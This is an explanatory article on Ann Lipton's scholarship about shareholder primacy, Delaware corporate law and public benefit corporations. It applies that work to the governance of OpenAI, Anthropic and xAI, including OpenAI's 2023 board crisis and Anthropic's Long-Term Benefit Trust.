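# Ann M. Lipton on corporate purpose and the governance of AI companies

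## Who Ann Lipton is and what the corporate purpose debate is about

Ann M. Lipton is an American legal scholar who works on corporate and securities law and holds the Laurence W. DeMuth Chair of Business Law at the University of Colorado. Much of Lipton's writing concerns corporate purpose, the question of whose interests corporate directors should serve and to what end. The question is far older than artificial intelligence, but it now has practical importance for AI because the leading developers are companies. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, have adopted unusual legal structures whose stated aim is to hold a commercial business to a public mission. Whether such structures could partly substitute for government regulation depends a good deal on what corporate law lets directors do and who can sue them.

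### From securities litigation to corporate purpose

Lipton came to the subject through litigation. After Harvard Law School and two clerkships, the second with Justice David Souter of the US Supreme Court, Lipton spent most of the years from 2002 to 2013 at three New York law firms that sue companies on behalf of investors. Lipton also worked for a few months during that period at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal securities regulator. Lipton then taught for two years at Duke and ten at Tulane before moving to Colorado in August 2025, according to Lipton's CV.

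Lipton's early articles stay close to that practice. *Manufactured Consent* (2016) is about companies that use their charters and bylaws to send shareholders' claims to arbitration, and *Reviving Reliance* (2017) is about securities litigation. From 2019 the titles turn to purpose and power, starting with *What We Talk About When We Talk About Shareholder Primacy* (2019). *Beyond Internal and External* (2020) is about the different ways of regulating corporate conduct, and *Not Everything is About Investors* (2020) is about disclosure to people who own no shares. *Every Billionaire is a Policy Failure* followed in 2024, and *The Legitimation of Shareholder Primacy* was forthcoming in 2025. Lipton also co-writes a standard casebook on securities regulation.

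Much of Lipton's work is commentary on current events. Lipton writes for the Business Law Prof Blog and frequently talks to reporters, often about Elon Musk, including his purchase of Twitter, his Tesla pay package, and his quarrel with Delaware's courts. Lipton also hosts the podcast *Shareholder Primacy*, which takes its name from the purpose debate, with Mike Levin, an activist investor and adviser.

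### How a Delaware corporation works

American companies can choose which state's corporate law governs them, wherever their offices are, and most large ones choose Delaware. Shareholders supply capital and get two main powers in return, the right to vote and the right to sell their shares. The law professor Velasco wants to make both rights more effective, but still takes for granted that the board of directors manages the company. Shareholders mainly use their votes to elect the board, which appoints the chief executive, approves mergers and other large decisions, and oversees the managers who do nearly everything else. Shareholders who dislike a decision generally can't overrule it, but they can vote for other directors or sell their shares.

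Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care and loyalty to those they serve. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before deciding, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) explained these duties in a comment on OpenAI's board, which had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and taken him back within days.

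Delaware's Court of Chancery, where judges sit without a jury, enforces these duties only if someone sues who has standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. For a breach of directors' duties, this is usually a shareholder. Employees and people who live next to the company's factory can't bring this claim, though they may have claims under other laws.

Even when a shareholder has standing to sue, the business judgment rule keeps courts from second-guessing informed decisions by directors who have no conflict of interest. Suppose a board delays a product six months for extra testing and loses a large contract because of it. If the directors read the reports, asked questions and had no personal stake, a judge will dismiss the suit without asking whether the delay was wise. If most of them owned shares in the rival that won the contract, the judge will examine the decision itself.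 Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises many technology companies, has described courts as holding firmly to this deference even as shareholders gained influence over boards. A board that skips the testing and ships the product early gets the same protection, provided that it informed itself first and broke no law.

All of this assumes that shareholders are many and scattered. When a company has a controlling shareholder, with enough votes or influence to direct it, director elections are not much of a check, and courts look harder at deals between the company and that shareholder.

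### For whom should directors run the company?

Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run a corporation for its shareholders. Critics want directors to also serve stakeholders, the people a company affects who are not its investors, such as workers, customers, users and the public. People disagree about whether "shareholder primacy" describes a legal duty, a goal or a division of power, and Lipton has written at length about that confusion.

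The New York University law professor Edward Rock (2020), in *For Whom is the Corporation Managed in 2020?*, dates the current round of the argument to January 2018, when Larry Fink, head of the asset manager BlackRock, told chief executives that their companies must serve a social purpose. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of leading American companies, followed with a statement that 181 of them signed. They committed themselves to customers, employees, suppliers, communities and shareholders, and did not rank the five. The statement drew attention because the same association had taken the opposite line in 1997, when it held that directors' paramount duty ran to stockholders and that other interests mattered only as a means of serving them. (One of the best-known critics of shareholder primacy in these years was the corporate lawyer Martin Lipton,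 a different person from Ann Lipton.)

The 1997 statement also contained the best argument for shareholder primacy, which is that a board told to balance everyone's interests has no criterion for settling conflicts among them. If a company closes an old factory, for example, its workers lose their jobs but its customers pay less. Directors who answer to both groups can defend closing the factory or keeping it open by pointing to whoever gains, so nobody can tell a good decision from a lazy or self-serving one. A single measurable goal, the value of the shares, gives investors and courts a standard to hold managers to.

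That argument does not depend on thinking that only shareholders matter. In what Rock calls the traditional view, other bodies of law protect everyone else: environmental rules limit pollution, labor law governs employment, competition law protects markets, and the tax system redistributes income. Managers then maximize the company's value within those limits. Their focus on shareholders is meant to raise general welfare, and regulation limits the harm it can do to others.

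Stakeholder theorists object on this point. Companies impose costs on people who hold no shares, which economists call externalities, and a manager who looks only at share value will ignore any such cost that the law does not put a price on. If a legislature will not limit carbon emissions, maximizing share value within the law means emitting carbon. Politicians from both major American parties have made this complaint. Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, argued in a 2019 report that shareholder primacy leads businesses to leave long-term costs to society out of their decisions. The Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a law requiring companies with more than $1 billion in sales to consider all stakeholders and let employees elect at least 40% of the board.

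Rock is unpersuaded by much of this. He thinks the debate revived because political deadlock after the 2008 financial crisis led people who had given up on legislation to turn to corporate law instead. He also thinks they treated four separate questions as one: what the law asks of directors, how economists should model the firm, how managers build valuable companies, and what large public companies owe society. A person can consistently favor shareholder primacy as the legal rule for directors and also think that companies owe society a great deal.

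The two main arguments conflict less than they seem to. The case for shareholder primacy depends on regulation covering the harms companies cause, and the stakeholder case is largely that it doesn't. But a stakeholder board would not work just because regulation had failed. Its directors would still have no rule for choosing between groups, and shareholders alone would still elect them unless the law also changed who votes, as Warren's bill would have done.

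### Ordinary corporations, nonprofits and public benefit corporations

Directors of an ordinary corporation serve the corporation and its shareholders. They may pay workers generously or give to charity as long as they can connect the expense to the company's long-run value. Courts rarely test that connection, so directors have wide discretion in daily business, but they have less when someone offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used the sale of Twitter as an example. He argued that even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, turning down his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

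That slightly overstates the law. In 2011 the Court of Chancery let the directors of Airgas, a supplier of industrial gases, keep blocking a hostile bid well above the earlier market price, because they believed in good faith that the company was worth more. But directors of an ordinary corporation cannot easily refuse a full price for reasons unrelated to shareholders' returns, such as worry about the state of public debate.

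A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may make large profits, but it cannot distribute them to owners, and its directors must pursue its charitable purpose. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast explained that donors should not expect anyone to run it for their financial benefit. Foley & Lardner note that Delaware courts judge the care and loyalty of nonprofit directors by largely the same standards as those of business directors. Nonprofit directors, however, owe their loyalty to the charitable purpose. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case about a charitable foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control such a foundation have a special duty to further its charitable aims and safeguard its property.

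Nonprofits have no shareholders who could sue, so enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general. An article in ProMarket points out that under nonprofit law, private individuals with no financial stake make the most important judgments about the public interest, and regulators do very little to check the substance of those judgments.

Delaware's legislature added the public benefit corporation (PBC) to state law in 2013. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' interests, the interests of those whom the company's activities affect, and a stated public benefit (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Each company writes its own public benefit statement. Anthropic's is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ..." (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

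Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, stressed in *Profit or Purpose?*, an episode of the podcast Capitalisn't, that a PBC is still a for-profit company, one with permission to consider something besides profit. The Delaware statute is stricter on its face, since it requires directors to balance the three interests. But "permission" is a fair description of the practical effect, because the statute assigns no weights to those interests, and an informed director with no conflict of interest satisfies the duty with any decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. A PBC board is therefore free to give up revenue for the sake of safety, and a board that wants to put revenue ahead of safety has almost as much freedom to do so.

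Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's plans to restructure, pointed out that directors of a public benefit corporation, unlike those of a nonprofit, have no primary duty to put the mission first unless the company writes one into its charter. The Business Roundtable's old objection also applies, because public benefit is much harder to measure than profit, and a board with three interests to balance can justify most decisions. Delaware's lawmakers gave directors no criterion for balancing those interests, left the choice to them, and in effect told the courts not to intervene.

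Large companies have little experience as PBCs. The listed PBCs that ABC News named before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, including the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, were far smaller than Anthropic. OpenAI combines two of the forms. Since October 2025, its commercial business has been a PBC controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation.

### What Lipton has said about AI companies

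Not much, at least in writing. Lipton's CV, whose latest entry dates from September 2025, lists no article on AI. It does list four news stories that quote Lipton on OpenAI:

- Politico, November 27, 2023, on OpenAI and the future of the corporation, ten days after the board fired Altman;
- Reuters, December 27, 2024, on OpenAI's plan for a new for-profit structure;
- the Financial Times, February 10, 2025, on an offer of about $100 billion by a group under Musk's leadership for control of OpenAI;
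- Sherwood News, May 14, 2025, on who would gain from OpenAI's becoming a PBC.

All four are comments to reporters on a particular piece of news, and all came before OpenAI completed its restructuring. The CV lists only selected media appearances, so there may be others.

The closest thing to a later statement is Lipton and Levin's *SpaceX IPO*, a podcast episode of May 27, 2026. It is relevant to AI because Musk's AI company, xAI, had by then become part of SpaceX, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that month. The episode's public listing has no description, so it shows only that Lipton discussed xAI's parent company, not what Lipton thinks of xAI. Two later episodes, one on closed-end funds in June and Lipton and Levin's *Proxy Season Crossover* in July, have titles on other subjects.

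Lipton's CV mentions "assorted posts" on the Business Law Prof Blog but gives no titles, so we cannot rule out posts about AI companies. The blog is still active. The CLS Blue Sky Blog, Columbia Law School's site on corporate law, linked to a new post there on December 3, 2026, without naming its author. In the dated record, Lipton's comments on AI companies are a handful of remarks about OpenAI. Anyone who says what Lipton's scholarship means for Anthropic or xAI is applying articles about other companies and is responsible for that inference.

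## What Lipton means by shareholder primacy, and what it leaves to outsiders

In 2013 an activist fund, Potomac Capital Partners, bought 9.4% of a small chip company called PLX Technology and ran three candidates for its board. Potomac promised a quick sale, while the existing directors promised long-term improvement. Holders of 70% of the stock backed Potomac, and one of the new directors, Eric Singer, took over the sale process and found a buyer at $6.50 a share. Dissenting shareholders sued. In 2018 a Delaware judge, J. Travis Laster, concluded that Singer had breached a director's duties, because Potomac wanted fast profits and the stockholders as a whole had an interest in long-term value. But those stockholders had voted for the fast sale. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Shareholder Primacy*, Lipton (2019) uses the case to ask who decides what shareholders want.

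### Wealth or wishes

"Shareholder primacy" can mean that directors must maximize shareholders' long-term wealth, or that shareholders choose the company's goals, whatever they are. The two meanings coincide only if every shareholder wants only long-run returns from that company, and Lipton gives several reasons why shareholders want other things. Some investors need cash soon, and others accept a lower return for ethical reasons. A fund that owns both companies in a merger may not mind if one of them sells too cheaply. A union pension fund may prefer high wages to a higher share price. Theorists could ignore these differences while most shareholders were scattered individuals who rarely expressed a view. By 2019, institutions held 70% to 80% of the shares in the thousand largest American companies, and their preferences were easy to see.

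How much power shareholders should have is a separate question from corporate purpose, though writers often conflate the two. Lipton explores both meanings of "shareholder primacy" in the 2019 article. In the 2025 article, she adopts the traditional meaning, a duty to maximize value for shareholders.

The law sometimes puts shareholders' interests first and sometimes their wishes. Delaware courts have held that directors may do what they believe will benefit shareholders even when they know the shareholders disagree. But since a 2015 ruling, *Corwin v. KKR*, those courts have generally left a merger alone once informed shareholders have approved it, whether or not the directors got the best price. Federal rules let shareholders put proposals on a company's ballot, yet the people who write them nearly always add a financial reason. For example, when the advocacy group As You Sow asked Starbucks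 to report on greener coffee cups, the group warned of a backlash from customers. Lipton remarks that Starbucks's sales were probably not the group's main concern.

Defenders of wealth maximization usually justify it as a bargain that investors would have struck. They argue that nobody can list in advance everything directors should do, so people will invest only if directors promise to pursue the one thing all investors want. Lipton answers that other bargains are at least as plausible. Most investors are workers saving for retirement. They know that companies can cut their pay, pollute their towns and lobby against laws that would stop either, so they might well prefer directors who show some restraint in pursuing profit. For example, labor funds have refused to invest with private equity firms that replace union workers, and firms have accommodated them. This shows that such bargains are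 possible, though not that most investors want them. Lipton concedes that investors may bargain differently over a private equity fund, which has a limited life, than over a company that may last indefinitely.

The other justification is that wealth maximization is good for society. A high share price may be a sign that a company creates more than it consumes, and a long-term outlook may discourage reckless risks. Lipton doesn't object to a government choosing a purpose for companies on these grounds, only to disguising it as the shareholders' choice. Citizens can challenge wealth maximization as a public policy, and the state could choose another purpose instead, but citizens have less reason to question a private contract.

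The disguise also creates conflicting legal duties. Hester Peirce, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, held that a fund that promises its investors to pursue social goals must do so, but that companies must not sacrifice long-term value to satisfy it. Lipton points out that, on this view, the law requires some shareholders to demand things that directors must legally refuse.

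### Bainbridge's defense and Lipton's reply

The corporate law scholar Stephen Bainbridge makes the opposing case in *The Profit Motive* (2023), which Lipton (2024) reviewed for the Harvard Law Review in *Will the Real Shareholder Primacy Please Stand Up?* Bainbridge argues that directors have, and should have, a legal duty to maximize shareholder value. His legal argument starts with *Dodge v. Ford*, a 1919 case in which Henry Ford withheld a dividend and spoke of spreading the benefits of industry to his workers. The Michigan Supreme Court ordered Ford to pay, reasoning that a business corporation exists mainly for its stockholders' profit. Bainbridge then traces the principle into recent Delaware decisions.

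Bainbridge's moral argument rests on who bears the risk. Employees and customers have contracts and protective laws, while shareholders get only what is left after everyone else is paid. He adds an argument from the law professor Robert Miller that if contracts and laws already guarantee everyone else a minimum, a board that "balances" interests can only take from shareholders. Bainbridge also thinks that profit-seeking mostly benefits society, and that no rival goal gives directors a usable rule for decisions.

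Lipton agrees with him that a Delaware board's formal duty, while the company is solvent, is to maximize shareholders' wealth, and that executives cannot be relied on to look after everyone out of goodwill. Six days after the Business Roundtable issued its 2019 statement, its officials explained that they had not repudiated shareholders' interests and that companies must treat others fairly to earn returns.

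But a formal duty has little effect if no court enforces it. In a 1968 Illinois case, *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, the controlling shareholder of the Chicago Cubs refused to install lights for night baseball, apparently out of concern for the neighborhood. The judges supplied their own business reasons for the refusal and dismissed a minority shareholder's suit. Lipton argues that directors stay focused on returns mainly because shareholders alone elect them.

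Bainbridge criticizes people who want to rewrite directors' duties, but many reformers now want to use shareholders' votes or put employees on boards. Shareholders who ask for less pollution are giving managers an instruction, so the complaint that managers have no rule to follow loses some of its force. Lipton thinks Bainbridge misses a better objection, that the asset managers who cast most of the votes have no more right than chief executives to spend other people's savings on the public good. In response to the claim that profit-seeking is good for society, Lipton argues that if responsible conduct is unprofitable, that counts against shareholder primacy.

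Lipton's most original suggestion is that disagreement inside a company may be useful in itself. A company with a single goal and one small group in charge can lobby and expand efficiently. Shareholders with conflicting demands, or employees on the board, would slow it down and weaken its political influence. The German law professors Jens Dammann and Horst Eidenmüller make a similar case for employee directors. But a divided board might delay a safety measure as easily as a dangerous product, and Lipton admits that powerful shareholders could use their leverage to extract money for themselves.

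### A disclaimer from Delaware

In a 2005 case about Toys "R" Us, a Delaware judge wrote that stockholders are the only group whose interests the corporation serves as an end and not as a means. In *The Legitimation of Shareholder Primacy*, Lipton (2025) finds such language "almost sociopathic" out of context, but reads it as "something like a cry for help". On this reading, the judges are in effect warning that corporate law cannot control what companies do to society, and that someone else must. In the European Corporate Governance Institute podcast episode *Corporate Governing and the Role of Shareholder Primacy with Ann Lipton*, Lipton calls such language a disclaimer. This is Lipton's clearest statement that outsiders must look beyond corporate law, and it concerns companies in general.

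According to the 2025 article, shareholder primacy became popular after the business scandals of the 1960s and 1970s, when the public stopped trusting executives to act as statesmen. It made private power look acceptable by promising to constrain managers and keep politics out of business. But the public accepts the arrangement only if companies seem to behave well, so social concerns keep returning in the language of investor protection.

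Lipton's main example is Tesla. In January 2024 a Delaware judge canceled a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $55.8 billion, although shareholders had approved it and the company's value had soared. Lipton suspects that many who cheered were worried less about Tesla's investors than about the public power that such wealth gives one man. Tesla's governance, in Lipton's words, "did not fail Tesla—it failed everyone else". A Delaware court had no way to put that in a judgment. (The state's supreme court restored the package in December 2025.)

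### Fiduciary duty and the Meta ruling

Fiduciary duties can stop directors from enriching themselves at the company's expense, but they don't protect bystanders as such. Under these duties, the harm a product does to people who never bought it matters only to the extent that it leads to fines, damages or lost sales for the company.

Lipton identifies one case in which people other than shareholders can enforce these duties. Under a 2007 Delaware decision, creditors may sue directors on behalf of an insolvent company. By that logic, an injured person who had won damages that the company could not pay might qualify as a creditor, but any money recovered from the directors would go to the company.

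A lawsuit against Meta tested whether the duties extend further. James McRitchie, who owned Meta shares as part of a diversified portfolio, argued that its directors had pursued Meta's profits in ways that harmed the wider economy, and therefore the other companies that a typical Meta shareholder owns. The theory has support from the law professors Madison Condon and Jeffrey Gordon, who have argued that diversified funds have a financial reason to restrain companies whose pollution or other harms reduce the value of the rest of the portfolio.

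In April 2024 Laster, the judge in the PLX case, dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. He held that directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in the directors' own company and need not protect those shareholders' other investments. An outsider's position is weaker still, since even a Meta shareholder could not use these duties to complain about harm outside Meta. Diversified funds can still vote on their wider interests. As Lipton notes, shareholders may vote for any reason, while managers must formally act for the individual firm.

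Lipton quotes the decision, in which Laster wrote that anyone who wants Delaware to address the harm companies do to others must take politics into account, because businesses that disliked the state's approach could incorporate elsewhere.

### The shareholder vote

Shareholders normally vote in proportion to the shares they hold, so those who invest most have the most say. They can replace directors, block a merger or press for a change of policy. In 1970 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader led a campaign to make General Motors' board more attentive to social responsibility, but the company's shareholders were too scattered to organize. Large institutions can coordinate more easily. Lipton cites a hedge fund that worked with CalSTRS, the California teachers' pension fund, to reduce the harm that companies do to others. She thinks such coalitions may produce reasonable results.

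People without shares depend on the sympathy or self-interest of those coalitions. They can buy a share, but one vote among billions won't change the outcome. Investors also don't represent the public, since many people own little or no stock. If the company has a controlling shareholder, even a united group of pension funds may be unable to elect a single director.

### The shareholder lawsuit and Delaware's 2025 amendments

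A shareholder who accuses directors of harming the company usually sues on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit, and the company collects any damages. In 2015 a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. Four years later the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors for failing to oversee food safety. Such suits give boards a reason to watch for danger, but their purpose is to repair the company's losses, so the families of the dead need their own claim. Lipton argues more broadly that courts enforce directors' duties only when shareholders disagree. If a harmful product makes every shareholder richer, there may be nobody with the right to sue who wants to.

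In March 2025, Delaware amended its corporate law, making these suits harder to win. The amendments mainly concern deals in which a director or controlling shareholder has a personal interest. Approval by a suitable board committee or by disinterested shareholders now protects many such deals from challenge. The legislature also restricted shareholders' access to internal documents and narrowed the definition of a controlling shareholder. To qualify as one, a person must now have majority voting power, the power to choose most of the board, or at least a third of the votes together with managerial authority.

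Lipton considers the new safeguards "almost comically undemanding." In her example, a board with a conflicted majority picks a committee of three directors whom it regards as independent. Even if a court later finds that two of them were not, the deal stands if the third approved it. Boards can also rely on stock exchange tests of independence, which cover a director's ties to the company, although the problem is usually ties to the person on the other side of the deal. Lipton adds that shareholders asked to approve a deal need not receive the specific facts about conflicts that the statute requires for directors. The statute does require an "informed" vote, so courts may still require companies to disclose those facts.

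Supporters of the amendments wanted companies to know in advance which procedures would protect a deal. They also feared that Delaware could lose its business of chartering companies, which provides a large part of the state's revenue. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini had complained in 2024 that the courts were growing suspicious of boards, especially at companies backed by venture capital. Some of Lipton's own evidence supports the case for the amendments. Tesla's shareholders voted to leave for Texas, few investor groups other than pension funds fought the amendments, and researchers have struggled to show that incorporating in Delaware makes shareholders richer.

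Other evidence goes against them. TripAdvisor's public shareholders overwhelmingly opposed a move to Nevada, where directors face less risk of liability, but the controlling shareholder's votes passed it. The law professors Kenneth Khoo and Roberto Tallarita found that Delaware companies lost market value after lawmakers proposed the amendments. Lipton criticizes the amendments but warns that the fall may reflect uncertainty about litigation.

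Several shareholders challenged the amendments under Delaware's constitution, but the state's supreme court upheld them in February 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*. The loss to outsiders is indirect. Lipton thinks the old formalities did more to reassure and protect the public than to enrich investors, which helps explain why managers and many shareholders gave them up.

### The PBC's duty to balance

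The public benefit corporation is the one form here whose directors must take outsiders into account. In a footnote to the 2024 review, Lipton describes benefit corporations as companies that exist only because their shareholders want them to. Delaware's corporation law supports this description. Section 365 requires directors to balance shareholders' interests with those of the people the company's conduct affects, but this requirement creates no duty to those people. Under Section 367, only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million in stock if that is less and the company is listed, can sue over the balance.

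Suppose a PBC worth $500 billion releases a product that injures 1,000 people who never used it. If the company is private, shareholders who think the board ignored those people need 2% of $500 billion, or $10 billion in stock, before they can sue. They may pool their holdings, but only founders, large funds and corporate backers are likely to get there. If the company is listed, they need $2 million, which is 0.0004% of its value. Going public therefore makes this suit available to many more investors. (For any listed PBC worth over $100 million, the $2 million figure is the lower one.)

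The injured people cannot bring the suit because they hold no shares. Buying stock later would not easily let them sue. If each of them bought $2,000 of stock after the listing, together they would own $2 million, but section 327 requires a shareholder in a derivative suit to have owned shares at the time of the conduct in question.

Shareholders who qualify still have to overcome the wide discretion the statute gives informed, unconflicted directors. Even if they win, they will probably get a court order but no damages. Unless the charter provides otherwise, an unconflicted director who fails to balance interests as the statute requires has not acted in bad faith or disloyally, and most charters excuse directors from paying damages for lesser failings.

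Tort law, which covers wrongful injuries to others, is more promising. The 1,000 people can sue the company for their own losses without owning a share. They will generally have to prove that the company was careless or the product defective, and that this caused their injuries, which can be difficult with a new technology. If they all succeed and receive $50,000 each, the company pays $50 million, or 0.01% of its value. If a month's delay for testing would have cost $200 million, releasing the product was cheaper. A PBC's directors could have chosen the delay anyway, but corporate law gave the people at risk no right to require it.

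## OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the light of Lipton's work

Lipton thinks directors attend to profit mainly because only shareholders elect them. In 2023, OpenAI's investors did not elect its directors. According to *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later set up for-profit subsidiaries to pay for computing power and staff, but the nonprofit's board still governed the whole organization. If the right to elect directors were all that mattered, that board should have been free to put the mission first.

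### OpenAI's board and its employees

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, accusing him of not being consistently candid with it. The directors needed nobody's permission, as Confino (2023) noted in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. Microsoft had put more than $10 billion into OpenAI, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard the news only minutes before Altman did, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* (2023).

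By November 20 the vast majority of OpenAI's 700 or so employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, where Nadella had offered him a new laboratory, unless the remaining directors resigned. The board still had every legal power it had used three days earlier, but it stood to lose most of the company's staff. Altman was back within a day or two, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

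Lipton commented on the affair in a Politico article by Ben Schreckinger on November 27. Her view that formal duties are weak when nobody with power wants to enforce them helps explain part of what happened. But the affair casts some doubt on her suggestion that employees with a say in a company might slow it down. OpenAI's employees had more leverage than any worker representative on a German board, and they used it to bring back the chief executive. Many of them also had a financial stake in the company's success. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) calls people in this position "superstakeholders" and argues that they push AI companies toward profit even when shareholders can't. Lipton was writing about ordinary employees, whose interests differ more from those of investors.

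A later review by WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI's board had hired, attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about safety, so the episode may not have been a case of safety losing to money. Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened. Either way, the board had the authority to remove Altman but could not make the removal last.

### From nonprofit subsidiary to public benefit corporation

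In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a PBC that the nonprofit would no longer control. Lipton commented on the plan to Reuters, and in February 2025 she commented to the Financial Times on an offer from Musk's group for control of OpenAI. The board rejected the offer. In May 2025, after Musk had sued and state attorneys general had questioned the plan, OpenAI announced that the business would still become a PBC but the nonprofit would keep control of it.

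Lipton discussed this version with Sherwood News, in *Who's the real winner when OpenAI becomes a public benefit corporation?* She noted that a PBC's directors may favor either the mission or the shareholders, and doubted the mission was the main reason for the change. OpenAI's business was then a limited liability company (LLC), and Lipton said the people running it had "no fiduciary obligations of any kind", which made it harder to attract investors and staff. (In Delaware, managers of an LLC owe these duties by default, but the owners can agree to remove them.) If Lipton is right, OpenAI adopted a form known for its public mission partly to give investors the protections of a normal corporation.

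Lipton called enforcement of a PBC's mission "unbelievably weak" and thought that OpenAI's need for investment would determine its behavior whatever legal form it chose. The events of 2023 support her view. However, the final terms of OpenAI's restructuring, which she had not seen, gave two state attorneys general a larger role than they have at an ordinary PBC.

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company but appoints and removes every director. Microsoft was left with about 27% and cannot vote out any of them. By Lipton's reasoning about elections, that should make the directors less attentive to investors. However, most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are largely supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's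 hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two partial exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

After an internal group assesses the risks, Altman or his designee decides whether a new model is safe enough to release. A condition negotiated with California's attorney general lets the Foundation's safety committee stop the release. The committee's members answer to the rest of the Foundation's board, which chooses its own successors under the supervision of the attorneys general. People harmed by a model have no vote and cannot sue to enforce the mission, but they can complain to the attorneys general or sue for their own injuries. OpenAI already faces several wrongful-death suits alleging that ChatGPT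 contributed to self-harm and violence, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Harvard Law*.

### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and could design their company's governance from the start. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic concedes that PBC status permits directors to weigh the public interest but leaves them accountable only to stockholders. Lipton makes a similar complaint about enforcement. Anthropic responded by changing who elects the directors. Lipton thinks the power to elect directors is the real power in a company, though none of her known work addresses Anthropic.

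Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company. It has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, and it kept that right when Anthropic listed its shares in November, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*. One of those four appointments needs an additional approval, so the trust can make only three on its own. The trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and they choose their own successors.

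Four of the five trustee seats were filled in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the trustees as Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Their experience is impressive, but none of them made a career in AI safety. After a close reading of the company's filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

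In its prospectus, Anthropic states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If they think a model is too dangerous to release, they can advise against releasing it and replace the directors they elected, but they cannot stop the release themselves. The board could stop it, but Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that executives defer to the board on such a decision.

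A right to elect most of the board also gives the trust less power when one of its seats is empty. In early October 2026, the trust had filled only three of its four seats, so its directors made up half of a six-member board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the chief executive, Dario Amodei, generally broke ties under the charter then in force. The trust's three directors therefore could not have outvoted the other three.

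Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining three directors. The share carries no right to profits, and issuing more stock does not dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. It lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

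Everyone else with ordinary shares splits the remaining 49.9%. Anthropic warned these buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares carry almost no voting rights, so any influence they have comes from contracts. Zinner notes that Anthropic's suppliers have rights over when it can draw on promised financing and what happens if it misses a payment, but finds no sign that anyone has used these rights to pressure the company.

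Lipton's remark that OpenAI's need for investment would dictate its behavior may also apply to Anthropic. The company has committed to roughly $900 billion in spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The share sale raised about $117 billion after costs, so Anthropic should be able to afford a delayed product next year. If it has to keep raising money on that scale, its directors will need to keep investors happy even though investors did not elect them.

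Delaware's 2025 definition of a controlling shareholder seems to cover both the founders' group, which has a majority of the general vote, and the trust, which can choose most of the board. If so, courts would look harder at a deal in which either had a personal interest. The definition would not help someone injured by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, who would have to sue over the injury itself. The listing made it easier for small investors to sue over how the board balances interests.

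### The Ben & Jerry's risk

Most critics expect people like Anthropic's trustees to do too little, because the company needs money and its staff own shares. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, warn in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026) that such people may also do too much. They call them "self-appointed mission guardians". Investors can't replace these guardians, and no one can pay them for results because benefit to humanity is too open-ended to measure. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may therefore hurt investors and set back their own cause.

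Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to let a board of independent directors, who chose their own successors, protect the brand's social mission. For about twenty years, the directors and Unilever settled their disputes in private. In July 2021, the directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company's Israeli distributor. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the directors and Unilever went to court. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the distributor permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls.

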